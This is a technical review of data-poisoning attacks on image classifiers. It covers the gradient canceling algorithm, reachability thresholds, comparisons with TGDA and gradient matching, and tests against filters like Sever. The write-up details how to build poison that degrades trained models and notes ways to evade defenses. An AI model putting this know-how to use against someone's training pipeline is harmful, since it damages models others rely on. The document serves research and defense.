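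### The objective, line by line

On the mixed training set, the average gradient at the target parameters w is (1 − λ) g(clean) + λ g(poison), where g(clean) and g(poison) are the average gradients on the clean and the poisoned images. Dividing by 1 − λ turns the condition for a zero gradient into g(clean) + ε g(poison) = 0. GC minimizes half the squared length of the left side:

½ ‖g(clean) + ε g(poison)‖²

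The algorithm takes the clean training set, the target parameters, the budget and a step size, and runs as follows:

1. Draw ε × n images at random from the n clean training images and use copies of them, with their labels, as the initial poison.
2. Compute g(clean) at the target parameters.
3. Compute g(poison) at the target parameters.
4. Compute the objective. The sum inside it, g(clean) + ε g(poison), is the residual r, the part of the clean gradient that the poison has not yet canceled.
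5. Move every poisoned image a short step in the direction that lowers the objective. For one image, the gradient is M r / n, where M contains the mixed second derivatives of that image's loss, as in TGDA.
6. If the images have to meet a constraint, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, replace each one with the nearest image that does.
7. Return to step 3, and output the poison after the last round.

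Lu and colleagues ran this loop for 1,000 epochs on every model, using gradient descent with momentum. They changed the images but kept the labels.

GC fixes the weights w before the loop and uses the equation they would satisfy after training, so it needs neither TGDA's H⁻¹g nor a victim model that keeps training. The poisoned images appear in that equation directly, through their gradients at w, and automatic differentiation computes M r with about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. The attacker trains one clean model to make the target, and the victim trains once on the finished poison. However, each poisoned image is a separate set of variables, so the computation grows with the poisoning budget, unlike with TGDA's generator.

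For a deep network, a zero gradient at w does not guarantee that training ends there. The victim may settle at another point with zero gradient, or w may be unstable, so that small steps lead away from it. Lu and colleagues mention that the definition of a reachable target could include conditions on curvature or stability, but GC does not impose any. Only retraining can show whether the victim ends up near the target.

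The search can also get stuck, because GC gives all the images equal weight and changes their pixels, which makes the problem non-convex in general. The objective would be convex if the attacker could instead give each possible image any share of the poison, because g(poison) is a weighted average and therefore linear in the shares. Lu and colleagues describe an algorithm for this version that adds one image per step and then readjusts the shares. They did not adopt it, because finding each new image is hard when the model is a neural network, and the attacker would still have to draw an actual dataset from the shares.

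### A mean moved from 0 to 5

The one-weight model shows what canceling requires. Its loss on a number z is ½(w − z)², with gradient w − z, so training sets w to the mean of the data. Suppose the clean data have mean 0 and the attacker wants the trained weight to be 5.

At w = 5, the average clean gradient is 5 − 0 = 5. If every poisoned point has the value z, the poison's gradient is 5 − z, and the condition is:

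5 + ε (5 − z) = 0, so z = 5 + 5/ε

With a 3% budget, z is about 172, so the mean of the mixture is 0.03 × 172 / 1.03, or about 5. With a 10% budget, z is 55.

To find this value by gradient descent, GC would start from a typical clean value, z = 0. The residual is 5 + 0.03 × 5 = 5.15, and the gradient of the objective with respect to z is −0.03 × 5.15, or about −0.15. A step size of 100 moves z to 15.45 and lowers the residual to 4.69. Each step removes 9% of the remaining residual, so less than 1% of the initial residual is left after 49 steps. The weight stays at 5 throughout.

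Now suppose no value may exceed 10, as pixel limits would require. Each poisoned point then has a gradient of at most 5 in size at w = 5, so canceling the clean gradient of 5 takes as many poisoned points as clean ones, or ε = 1. With a 3% budget, the attacker does best by setting z = 10, which leaves a residual of 4.85. The poison moves the victim's weight toward the target, but only to 0.29.

### Accuracy drops

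The table gives the accuracy drops at a 3% budget for GC, TGDA and gradient matching, an earlier attack that Lu and colleagues adapted for the comparison. The third column gives the drop for the target parameters themselves.

| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | Target parameters | GC | Gradient matching | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 70.87 | 22.97 | 3.33 | 2.79 |
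| Fully connected network, MNIST | 98.04% | 20.03 | 6.10 | 2.82 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 24.78 | 9.55 | 2.01 | 1.11 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 21.69 | 13.73 | 6.01 | 5.54 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 24.77 | 13.22 | 5.53 | 4.42 |

The tables of tests against defenses print 22.79 instead of 22.97 for logistic regression, probably because someone swapped two digits.

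GC did 2.5 to 8.6 times as much damage as TGDA. The convolutional network's errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images rose from 87 to 1,042, and ResNet-18's errors on CIFAR-10 rose from 505 to 1,878. Every accuracy drop is at least twice the poisoning budget ε, which comes closer to the standard Lu and colleagues set in 2022 of a drop far larger than ε. But GC caused only 30% to 63% of the damage that the target parameters would cause, as one would expect when the targets are unreachable.

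In these runs, the poisoned pixels could take values outside the range of genuine images. Keeping them within that range reduced the accuracy drops on MNIST by about 40% to 50%. Lu and colleagues describe GC as clean-label because the labels match the source images, but with no limit on the pixels, a person might not recognize that a poisoned image matches its label.

At larger budgets the comparison changes:

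| Model and dataset | GC, 10% | Gradient matching, 10% | TGDA, 10% | GC, 100% | Gradient matching, 100% | TGDA, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 63.83 | 8.14 | 4.01 | 67.01 | 12.13 | 8.97 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 20.10 | 3.80 | 1.31 | 23.80 | 6.94 | 4.76 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 16.40 | 7.62 | 6.28 | 18.33 | 9.80 | 17.21 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 16.11 | 7.72 | 6.52 | 20.15 | 10.85 | 14.33 |

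On the fully connected network, GC lowered accuracy by 9.77 points at a 10% budget and by 12.05 at 100%, where there are as many poisoned images as clean ones. Raising the budget from 3% to 10% nearly tripled the accuracy drop for logistic regression but added less than three points to the drop on each ResNet. On ResNet-18, GC was only 1.12 points ahead of TGDA at a 100% budget. GC's target parameters for that network lower accuracy by 21.69 points, so more poison could have done little further damage.

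Lu and colleagues also tried a stronger attacker who can remove data. They replaced a random 3% or so of the clean MNIST images with GC's poison. The drops were 23.10, 6.35 and 9.62 points, at most 0.25 points larger than when they added the poison without removing clean images. Removing the most useful images might help the attacker more, but they did not test this.

Changing the target made a larger difference. Halving every weight of a linear classifier makes its predictions less confident without changing them, and a less confident target takes less poison to reach. With halved targets and a 3% budget, the accuracy drop from GC rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points on logistic regression, from 6.10 to 9.29 on the fully connected network and from 9.55 to 12.03 on the convolutional one. At a 100% budget, logistic regression lost 79.55 points, more than the 70.87 that the target itself loses,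 so the victim's final parameters must have differed from the target.

### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues published gradient matching in 2021 as a targeted attack, and other researchers soon adapted it to make unlearnable examples. Like GC, gradient matching keeps the weights fixed while it optimizes the poison, but it uses the clean model's weights.

The attack uses a reversed loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. Ordinary cross-entropy is −log p. Lowering the reversed loss makes a model less likely to give correct answers. The attacker computes the gradient of this loss on clean images to find how the weights would have to move to spoil the model. They then adjust the poison until its ordinary training gradient points in the same direction, as measured by cosine similarity, which ignores length. A victim that trains on the poison with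 the usual loss should then take steps in the harmful direction.

In the one-weight model, matching the desired gradient direction doesn't determine how far the poison moves the weight. Training moves the weight against the gradient, so an attacker who wants to raise it from its clean value of 0 needs a negative poison gradient there. Every positive value of z provides one, so z = 1 and z = 172 match the desired direction equally well. With a 3% budget, however, z = 1 moves the trained weight to 0.03, while z = 172 moves it to 5. GC distinguishes between these values because it checks whether the poison fully cancels the clean gradient at the given budget.

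Lu and colleagues saw the same difference with least-squares regression on synthetic data. GC reached its target at every budget they tried, while gradient matching ended at different weights for each budget. They add that the reversed loss can have gradients on a different scale from the ordinary loss, so the attacker can usually hope to match only the gradients' direction. Gradient matching also has no term for the share of the data that stays clean, because attackers who use it to make unlearnable examples alter the whole training set.

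Despite these weaknesses, gradient matching did more damage than TGDA on all five models at a 3% budget, though its lead on ResNet-18 was only 0.47 points. At a 100% budget, TGDA did more damage on both ResNets and on the fully connected network, where it lowered accuracy by 5.49 points and gradient matching lowered it by 4.03. When Lu and colleagues introduced TGDA in 2022, they did not compare it with gradient matching, an existing method that could match or beat it at small budgets.

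### Using TGDA's models as targets

GC can target any weights, including those produced by another attack. Lu and colleagues suggest using it to improve other attacks by searching for a smaller set of poison that leads to the same model. They tested this on MNIST, using models that TGDA had reached with a 100% budget as targets.

| Model | TGDA at 100% (the target) | GC at 3% | GC at 10% | GC at 100% | TGDA at 3%, for comparison |
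|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8.97 | 2.66 | 3.39 | 5.53 | 2.79 |
| Fully connected network | 5.49 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 4.99 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network | 4.76 | 0.98 | 2.10 | 4.68 | 1.11 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that GC can reach such models however they were produced. The accuracies support this for the two networks at a 100% budget, although similar accuracy does not prove that the weights match. On logistic regression, GC needed 2.33 poisoned images per clean one to lower accuracy by 8.35 points. TGDA had caused the full 8.97-point drop with a 100% budget, so a smaller poisoned set can do this much damage, but GC did not find one.

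The 3% columns help explain why GC does so much better than TGDA in the main comparison. When GC aimed at TGDA's models, it did slightly less damage than TGDA on all three. With GradPC targets and the same number of poisoned images, it did four to nine times as much damage as TGDA. Most of GC's advantage therefore seems to come from the choice of target, and its optimization is not clearly better than TGDA's.

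### Were earlier attacks under-optimized?

Lu and colleagues conclude from the main comparison that existing attacks were under-optimized. The evidence is strong for TGDA and gradient matching at small budgets, because GC reduced the same models' accuracy far more with the same number of added images. This holds whether or not GC's own poison is close to the best possible. GC's lead may come partly from its freedom to use extreme pixel values, but on MNIST it still reduced accuracy more than both other attacks when the pixels stayed in range.

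More computation alone would probably not have made TGDA effective. Its best setting in 2022 lowered logistic regression's accuracy by only 3.06 points, while GC lowered it by 22.97. TGDA starts near clean images and clean weights, where the validation loss is almost flat, and climbs from there. GC starts from weights that are already bad, so it doesn't have to find a path to them. This explanation fits the results with TGDA's models as targets, but Lu and colleagues did not test it directly.

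GC is under-optimized by the same standard. Halving the target's weights nearly doubled the damage to logistic regression without using more resources, and the random changes in the GradPC tests suggest that damaging weights may exist much closer to the clean ones than GradPC found. The published drops are therefore not upper limits on the damage that 3% of added data can do.

The comparison is also limited because Lu and colleagues tested their own attack. Their tables do not report the spread between runs, which matters little for GC's lead but matters for the narrow gap between gradient matching and TGDA on ResNet-18. They started every retrained victim from the same random seed, so the results do not show how much the damage depends on the victim's starting weights. They acknowledge that GC also requires the clean training set and the victim's exact architecture.

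## How much poison a chosen parameter vector needs

Gradient canceling can target any weight vector, but a few percent of added data is too little to make training stop at some of them. In 2023, Lu and colleagues derived a threshold for how much poison a given vector needs, which an attacker can compute before running any attack.

They call a vector w reachable at a budget ε if some distribution of poisoned points makes the gradient of the mixed training set zero at w. This is the condition that GC tries to meet, and it can be written as:

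g(poison) = −g(clean) / ε

To cancel the clean data's average gradient at the chosen parameters, the poison's average gradient must point in the opposite direction and be 1/ε times as long, where ε is the poison budget. At a 3% budget, that is about 33 times as long. Some loss functions let a single example have a gradient of any size in any direction. Others restrict the gradient, so the attack needs a minimum amount of poison.

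A vector that is reachable with one budget is also reachable with any larger budget, because the attacker can use the extra poison to make a bigger copy of the same mixture of clean and poisoned data. Some vectors are unreachable at every budget because no training set has a zero gradient there. The definition does not account for how hard the poison is to find.

### Least-squares regression has no threshold

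Least-squares regression predicts w · x, the sum of the features x, each multiplied by its weight. Its loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and the target y, so the gradient with respect to w for one example is (w · x − y) x.

Suppose the poison needs an average gradient of v. The attacker can give every poisoned point the features x = v and the target y = w · v − 1. The prediction is then 1 above the target, so each point's gradient is v. This works for every w and every budget above zero. It also works with a penalty on large weights, because at a fixed w the penalty only adds a constant to the gradient the poison must cancel.

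Statisticians already knew that one bad point can move a least-squares fit arbitrarily far. Reachability means the attacker can also choose exactly where the fit ends up. With fewer poisoned points, however, the points have to lie farther from the clean data, as Lu and colleagues found when they ran GC on a small synthetic regression problem. Similarly, the poison value in the previous section's one-weight model was 5 + 5/ε, which grows as ε shrinks. Capping that value at 10 created a threshold for ε, so the absence of a threshold depends on unlimited feature values.

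### The threshold for logistic regression

Two-class logistic regression does have a threshold, even when the poison can take any value. The labels are +1 and −1, and x̃ is an example's features multiplied by its label. The margin t = w · x̃ is positive if w classifies the example correctly, and it increases with the model's confidence in the correct label. The loss is log(1 + eᵗ) − t, and its gradient with respect to w is −x̃ / (1 + eᵗ).

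The threshold follows in four steps:

1. Take the dot product of w with the reachability condition. This gives w · g(clean) + ε w · g(poison) = 0.
2. For a single example, the dot product of w with the gradient is −t / (1 + eᵗ), which depends only on the margin.
3. The quantity t / (1 + eᵗ) has a maximum. Setting its derivative to zero gives (t − 1) eᵗ = 1, so t is about 1.28 and the maximum is t − 1, or about 0.28. The exact value is W(1/e), where Lambert's function W(x) is the number u that solves u eᵘ = x.
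4. Whatever the poison is, w · g(poison) is therefore at least −0.28. The condition in step 1 can hold only if ε is at least w · g(clean) / 0.28.

The reachability threshold is:

τ = 3.6 × w · g(clean), or zero if that is negative

The dot product in these steps measures how the loss changes when all the weights grow in proportion. An example that w misclassifies pulls the weights toward zero, more strongly the more confident the mistake. An example that w classifies correctly pulls them outward, but only weakly, because scaling up the weights hardly changes the loss when the margin is small, and almost no loss remains to reduce when the margin is large. The outward pull is strongest at a margin of 1.28, where the model gives the correct label a probability of 78%.

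Target parameters with poor accuracy misclassify many clean examples, so the clean data pull them toward zero. The poison has to balance this pull, but each poisoned point can pull outward with a strength of at most 0.28. One clean example with a margin of −5 pulls inward with a strength of 4.97, so it takes 18 poisoned points to balance it.

For two classes the condition is also sufficient. The attacker puts every poisoned point at the same multiple of g(clean), which leaves one equation in one unknown, solvable whenever ε is at least τ. If w · g(clean) is negative, any budget is enough, but the points must be placed farther out as ε shrinks, roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

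The strongest outward pull depends on the loss. It is 1 for the hinge loss of a support vector machine, so offsetting the same imbalance takes fewer points than in logistic regression. Lu and colleagues also construct a loss whose strongest outward pull is zero, because examples on the correct side have no gradient, though they note that it would not be a sensible loss to train with. Under that loss, no finite amount of added data can produce a vector on which the clean data exert any pull.

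The constant 0.28 had already appeared in work on teaching, which looks for the smallest training set that leads a learner to a chosen model. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) studied learners that penalize large weights and train only on the teacher's data. In logistic regression, the penalty pulls the weights toward zero and each example pulls them outward by at most 0.2785, so teaching an exact vector against a penalty pull of 10 takes 36 examples. Ridge regression, which is least squares with such a penalty, needs only one example if the model has no intercept. If a poisoning victim uses a penalty, its pull adds to that of the clean data, so the attacker needs more poison than τ.

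Suya and colleagues could not compute their lower bound for logistic regression. The bound requires the largest loss difference between two models over all inputs, and for this loss a solver can only approximate that maximum. An underestimate would make the bound too high and therefore invalid. Computing τ, by contrast, takes one gradient on the clean data.

### Three clean points

A worked example in the same 2023 paper fits logistic regression, with a slope and an intercept, to three points on a line. The points at 1 and −1 are positive, and the point at 0 is negative. The best fit has a slope of 0 and an intercept of ln 2, which gives every point a 2/3 probability of being positive, equal to the share of positive points.

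Now suppose that the attacker wants both weights doubled. The slope stays 0 and the intercept becomes 2 ln 2, or 1.386, which raises the probability to 4/5. The calculation goes as follows:

1. At this target, the gradient for the intercept is −0.2 for each positive point and 0.8 for the negative one, which averages 0.133. The gradients for the slope cancel because the positive points lie on opposite sides of 0.
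2. The dot product with the weights is 1.386 × 0.133 = 0.185.
3. The threshold is 0.185 / 0.2785, or about 0.66. Lu and colleagues round the multiplier and get 0.67.

The attacker needs a poison set about two-thirds as large as the clean one, which here means two points. We can check this directly. Adding two positive points at 1 and −1 makes four of the five points positive, so the best fit gives a probability of 4/5 with a slope of 0.

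The original optimum needs no poison, because its gradient is already zero. At half the optimum, w · g(clean) is negative, so τ is also zero. This threshold assumes that the attacker can change every entry of a poisoned point, including the constant 1 that multiplies the intercept, which is fixed in real data. With ordinary negative points at 0, the attacker would need a budget of about 14% to halve the intercept. The threshold is still a valid lower bound, but it may be below the budget the attacker needs.

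Lu and colleagues ran GC on this dataset with a budget of 0.52. When they targeted the doubled optimum, the gradient stayed above zero at every learning rate they tried. They then divided the target by 1.1, which lowered τ to about 0.51, and the gradient quickly went to zero.

### Ten classes, 200 classes and deep networks

With c classes, a linear model has a set of weights for each class, and the dot product in the derivation becomes a c-by-c matrix in which every entry has to cancel. Lu and colleagues check only the sum of the diagonal entries, which again gives a single equation. A poison set that satisfies this equation may still leave individual entries uncancelled, so reaching the resulting threshold is necessary but not sufficient.

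The strongest outward pull of one example is W((c − 1)/e) for c classes, which grows from 0.28 for two classes to 1.10 for ten and 3.15 for 200. With many classes, the correct label can be well ahead of each wrong label while the wrong labels together still hold a lot of probability, so scaling up the weights lowers the loss considerably. Because each poisoned point can pull harder, the minimum budget is smaller.

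For a deep network, the same formula applies to the last layer, with the outputs of the earlier layers as its features. The formula leaves out the gradients of the earlier layers, which also have to vanish, so meeting the threshold is even less of a guarantee.

Lu and colleagues used the two-class formula for the published thresholds in their main experiments, although the models had ten and 200 classes. They found it "much more indicative" of when GC succeeds than the formula for c classes. The table gives thresholds from both formulas, with the accuracy drops for the GradPC targets and for GC.

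| Model and dataset | Published τ | Proven minimum | Drop at the target | GC, budget 10% | GC, budget equal to published τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 1.15 | 0.29 | 70.87 | 63.83 | 69.66 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 2.48 | 0.63 | 20.03 | 9.77 | 19.05 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.98 | 0.25 | 24.78 | 20.10 | 23.77 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.29 | 0.33 | 21.69 | 16.40 | 19.98 |
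| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 1.08 | 0.10 | 24.77 | 16.11 | 22.79 |

The proven minimum amount of poison is about 4 times smaller than the published value for ten classes and 11 times smaller for 200. For ResNet-18, poison would make up 56% of the mixed training set at the published value and 25% at the proven minimum. The claim that no attack can produce the target parameters with less poison than the threshold holds only for the proven minimum.

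One of the paper's experiments shows that the two-class figure is not a minimum. TGDA reached a set of logistic regression weights with a 100% budget, but the two-class formula gives a τ of 2.33 for those weights, which is a 233% budget. The ten-class formula gives about 0.59, which is consistent with TGDA reaching them with 100%. This comparison assumes that the TGDA victim had trained until its gradient was close to zero.

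The threshold is much smaller when the attacker wants to change only one prediction. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Lu, Kamath, Yu et al.) applies the ten-class formula to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each target is the clean model after one gradient step just large enough to give a chosen image the attacker's label. The average thresholds for different pairs of classes range from 0.04% to 0.34%, roughly 100 or more times smaller than the proven minimum for the GradPC target on the same kind of network. After such a small change, the loss on the clean data is still close to its minimum, so their gradient is small.

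That paper uses τ to rank targets by difficulty, without treating it as the budget an attack will need. For eight of the ten true classes, the label easiest for the attack to induce had a lower average τ than the hardest one. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between images, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

### Testing the threshold

The clearest test used a two-class dataset with two features. Lu and colleagues built it by repeating each of the four input combinations of the logical OR function 50 times with a little noise. Logistic regression classified the clean data perfectly. The researchers then chose a grid of target vectors that all had 0% accuracy, computed τ for each, and ran GC at a range of budgets. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% only when the budget was at least τ, as the theory predicts for two classes and unlimited poison.

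They repeated the comparison on a synthetic dataset with ten features and on the MNIST digits 1 and 7. GC again did about as much damage as writing the target weights into the model directly when the budget was above τ. The match became less exact as the number of features grew. They attribute this to GC's search, which gets harder with more features and may not finish.

The first ten-class experiment fixed the budget at 100% and varied how far GradPC moved the weights, which gave targets with different thresholds τ. For targets with τ above the budget, the leftover gradient leveled off above zero during GC's 1,000 epochs. A second experiment fixed the targets and varied the budget, with the same result. The gradient leveled off at a higher value when the budget was further below the threshold.

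A gradient that stays above zero could mean either that the target is unreachable or that GC got stuck in its non-convex search. On the three-point dataset, the second explanation is less likely because GC succeeded as soon as the target was reachable. For the networks, we can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right when the budget lies between the proven minimum and the published τ.

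With a budget equal to the published τ, GC did 92% to 98% of the damage done by the target weights. Lu and colleagues take this as confirmation that GC largely produces its targets once the budget passes the threshold. But at a 10% budget, GC already did 90% of the target's damage to logistic regression, 81% to the convolutional network and 76% to ResNet-18. That budget is below even the proven minimum for all three models, so the victims cannot have ended at the target weights. Lu and colleagues say the models show a "phase transition" at τ. This is true of whether a vector is reachable, but accuracy falls gradually and at much smaller budgets.

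### A threshold for weights, not for accuracy

The threshold applies to a single weight vector, but many vectors make the same predictions. Halving the weights of a linear classifier leaves its predictions unchanged but weakens the pull of the examples it misclassifies. A clean example with a margin of −5 pulls inward with a strength of 4.97. Halving the weights changes its margin to −2.5 and its pull to 2.31.

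This is why GC did more damage when Lu and colleagues halved its targets. The table gives the two-class τ and the accuracy drops on MNIST before and after halving.

| Model | τ, full target | τ, halved target | GC at 3%, full | GC at 3%, halved | GC at 10%, full | GC at 10%, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.15 | 0.54 | 22.97 | 44.11 | 63.83 | 67.22 |
| Fully connected network | 2.48 | 1.41 | 6.10 | 9.29 | 9.77 | 11.01 |
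| Convolutional network | 0.98 | 0.42 | 9.55 | 12.03 | 20.10 | 21.55 |

Halving the weights roughly halved τ. On logistic regression, the gain in damage was much smaller at a 10% budget than at 3%. Even the proven minimum for the halved logistic regression target, about 0.14, is more than four times the 3% budget, so GC did this damage without reaching its target. The experiments tested only this one factor, and a smaller one might do more damage.

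In theory, the same trick can be taken to an extreme. Take a classifier with a single weight, and suppose that x̃ is 1 for every clean example. Any negative weight misclassifies all of them, but weights closer to zero need less poison. A target of −1 has a τ of 2.63, which means more than two poisoned points for every clean one. τ falls to 0.19 for a target of −0.1 and to 0.018 for −0.01, so a 3% budget is enough for the last target. The poison consists of points with x̃ = −42, and a victim that trains on the mixture ends at a weight of −0.01. It gives the correct label of every clean example a probability of 49.75%, just under the 50% needed to classify it correctly.

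The same argument works for any two-class logistic regression with no restrictions on the poison points. Scaling w toward zero keeps the decision boundary the same but shrinks τ toward zero, so the attacker can produce any decision boundary with any budget above zero. Liu and Zhu found a similar result for teaching, where a single example is enough if the model has no intercept and the learner only has to get the decision boundary right. So τ alone does not limit the accuracy drop that a given budget can cause.

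In practice, the values that a poisoned point can take limit the attacker. If |x̃| cannot exceed 1 in the one-weight example, the best poison is a copy of a clean example with the wrong label. The attacker then needs slightly more poisoned points than clean ones to push the weight below zero.

### Damage without reaching the target

At a 3% budget, GC does harm even though it cannot reach any of its GradPC targets in the main comparison. When the poison cannot cancel the whole clean gradient, the victim stops at some point other than the target, where the gradients of the clean data and the poison balance.

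If the budget is too small to cancel the gradient at the target parameters, the victim can still end up accurate. In the one-weight classifier with a target weight of −1 and a 3% budget, GC's best poison is at x̃ = −1.28, which lowers the leftover gradient only from 0.731 to 0.723. A victim trained on this mixture ends at a weight of about 3.2 and classifies every example correctly. With a target of −0.01 and the same budget, the victim misclassifies every example.

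An attacker has more room when the model has many weights. For two-class logistic regression, the poison's average gradient can be any vector whose dot product with w is at least −0.28. The limit therefore applies only in the direction that scales w up or down. With a budget below τ, the poison can still cancel every other part of the clean gradient. The gradient left at the target pushes all the weights to shrink by the same factor, which doesn't change any predictions.

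The victim will probably end up with less confident weights that share many of the target's mistakes. This would explain why halving the target helps, since a halved target is closer to where the victim would end up, and why GC could do 90% of the target's damage to logistic regression at a 10% budget. The argument is exact only for the gradient at the target. As the weights shrink, the poison's gradient changes and cancels the rest less well. Lu and colleagues do not report how far the victims' final weights were from the targets, so the explanation is untested, and for deep networks it is only an analogy.

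To rule out a given accuracy drop, a defender would have to show that no parameter vector with that drop is reachable, since an attacker needs to reach only one. Lu and colleagues point out that their definition allows such a check in principle, but they credit a reviewer with the warning that it may take too much computation.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) gives defenders a bound on the damage that poisoning can do. It tracks training and computes lower and upper limits for each weight that hold under every poisoning a specified attacker could carry out. The bound is the damage done by the worst model within those limits. The limits may include weights that no poison could produce, so the guarantee holds but may overestimate the damage.

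There is evidence that poisoning a small share of the data can damage unprotected networks far more than GC's figures suggest. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) reports an attack that reduces neural networks to random guessing by poisoning as little as 1% of the data, although only in a worst-case scenario that favors the attacker.

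## What remains of the damage after filters, pixel limits and a change of model

In the main tests of TGDA and GC, the victim trains on every image it receives and uses the architecture the attacker planned for. A real victim could filter its data, reject images with impossible pixel values or train a different network. Lu and colleagues tested some of these changes in both papers, but they ran all the defense tests on MNIST, so they report no results for either ResNet with a defense.

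### How the defenses work

The simplest filter, used against pGAN, discards the training points with the highest loss. Influence-based removal estimates each example's effect on the trained model, using the example's gradient and products with the Hessian, and discards the examples with the largest effect.

Sever, a 2019 method that Kamath co-developed, detects outliers among the gradients. The victim puts each example's gradient in its own row of a matrix, subtracts the average row, and finds the direction in which the rows vary most. An example's outlier score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. The victim discards the examples with the highest scores.

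GC's poison should be easier for this filter to detect at small budgets. Suppose that, along one direction, half of the clean examples have a gradient of 0 at the target parameters and the other half have a gradient of 2, so the average is 1. At a 3% budget, the poison's gradients have to average −33.3 to cancel this. The overall average is then 0, and the outlier scores are 0 or 4 for the clean examples and about 1,111 for a typical poisoned one. At a 100% budget, the poison's gradients only need to average −1, and a typical poisoned example has a score of 1, which is lower than the scores of half the clean examples. The separation is less clear in practice, because Sever uses the gradients at the weights the victim has reached, which may be far from the target.

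MaxUp, a training technique from 2021, keeps every image, makes several randomly perturbed copies of each, and trains on the copy with the highest loss.

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), also from 2021, splits the training set into many non-overlapping parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and takes a vote. An added image lands in only one part, so it can change only one vote. If the winning label leads the runner-up by 100 votes, the attacker needs about 50 added images to overturn the result, since each image can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up.

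In these tests, the filters discarded the same percentage of points as the attacker had added. This helps the defender, who would not normally know that percentage.

### TGDA at a 3% budget

The table gives the accuracy drops that Lu and colleagues measured in 2022, in percentage points.

| Model on MNIST | No defense | High-loss removal | Influence-based removal | Sever | MaxUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
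| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.56 | 2.45 | 2.13 | 2.77 |
| Fully connected network | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.11 |

Sever was the only defense with a clear effect on the neural networks. It removed only about 12% of the damage to each network and 24% of the damage to logistic regression, though Lu and colleagues write that it significantly reduces TGDA's effectiveness. For the convolutional network, that is 13 fewer errors on 10,000 test images. The other defenses changed the networks' accuracy drops by at most 0.02 percentage points, which is about the variation between runs of the attack.

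Each filter discarded at least as many images as the attacker added, so Sever probably left much of the poison in the training set. The poison made against the two networks looks like ordinary digits, and its gradients may be ordinary too.

Lu and colleagues suggest that MaxUp fails because the attacker already anticipates the victim's retraining. But TGDA anticipates ordinary training, not training with MaxUp. MaxUp may instead fail because small random changes to a poisoned image do not alter its effect much.

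TGDA was also not designed to evade Sever. Lu and colleagues think an attacker might get past the filter by limiting the singular value that Sever uses, which would make the poison's gradients less conspicuous. They did not test this, so the Sever column shows the damage from an attacker who does not try to evade the filter.

### GC with and without a pixel limit

In 2023, Lu and colleagues tested GC's poison with and without clipping its pixels to the range of the clean training images. The table gives the accuracy drops at a 3% budget.

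| Model on MNIST | Pixel values | No defense | Influence-based removal | Sever | MaxUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Unlimited | 22.79 | 21.99 | 12.81 | 22.59 |
| Logistic regression | Clipped | 11.28 | 11.17 | 9.66 | 11.26 |
| Fully connected network | Unlimited | 6.10 | 5.59 | 3.22 | 6.08 |
| Fully connected network | Clipped | 3.25 | 3.16 | 2.26 | 3.24 |
| Convolutional network | Unlimited | 9.55 | 8.57 | 5.55 | 9.39 |
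| Convolutional network | Clipped | 5.87 | 5.56 | 4.36 | 5.83 |

For the convolutional network, the pixel limit reduces the drop in test accuracy from 9.55 to 5.87 points, and Sever then reduces it to 4.36. The network still makes 523 errors on the test set, compared with 87 after clean training. With the limit in place, influence-based removal recovers at most 0.31 points on any model, and MaxUp recovers at most 0.04.

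The results with clipped pixels are the better guide to what an outsider can do. An ordinary image file cannot store a pixel brighter than white or darker than black, so an attacker who posts images for a scraper to collect must stay within that range. Even a victim who accepts raw arrays can enforce the limit with a range check, which does not reduce accuracy.

The limit also makes the poison harder to filter because it prevents the most extreme gradients. The table shows how Sever's effect on the convolutional network changes with clipping and the budget.

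| Budget | Unlimited, before and after Sever | Damage removed | Clipped, before and after Sever | Damage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.55 → 5.55 | 42% | 5.87 → 4.36 | 26% |
| 10% | 20.10 → 16.55 | 18% | 12.50 → 11.32 | 9% |
| 100% | 23.80 → 21.05 | 12% | 13.32 → 12.51 | 6% |

Sever removes a smaller share of the damage as the budget grows. Lu and colleagues connect this with their least-squares experiment, in which the poison moved closer to the clean data as its quantity increased.

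They conclude that GC still largely outperforms TGDA and gradient matching after clipping and Sever. This is clearly true of TGDA, even when TGDA faces no defense. But on the fully connected network, GC lowers accuracy by 2.26 points under clipping and Sever, while gradient matching lowers it by 2.82 points without a defense. A fair comparison would apply clipping and Sever to gradient matching too.

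The clipped results may also understate the damage GC can do within the pixel limit. Its algorithm can clip the images after every step, which lets later steps make up for the lost strength, but the label in the tables, "GC with clipped output", suggests a single clip at the end.

### Did the ResNet tests use the limit?

The 2023 paper gives clipped figures only for MNIST and does not state whether the pixel limit applied in its main CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet tests. The MNIST figures in that main comparison were obtained without the limit, so GC probably had no pixel limit on the two ResNets either.

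If clipping removed the same share of the damage as it did on MNIST, GC's drop on ResNet-18 at a 3% budget would shrink from 13.73 points to roughly 7 or 8, not far above the drop from gradient matching. This is only an extrapolation from much simpler images and models.

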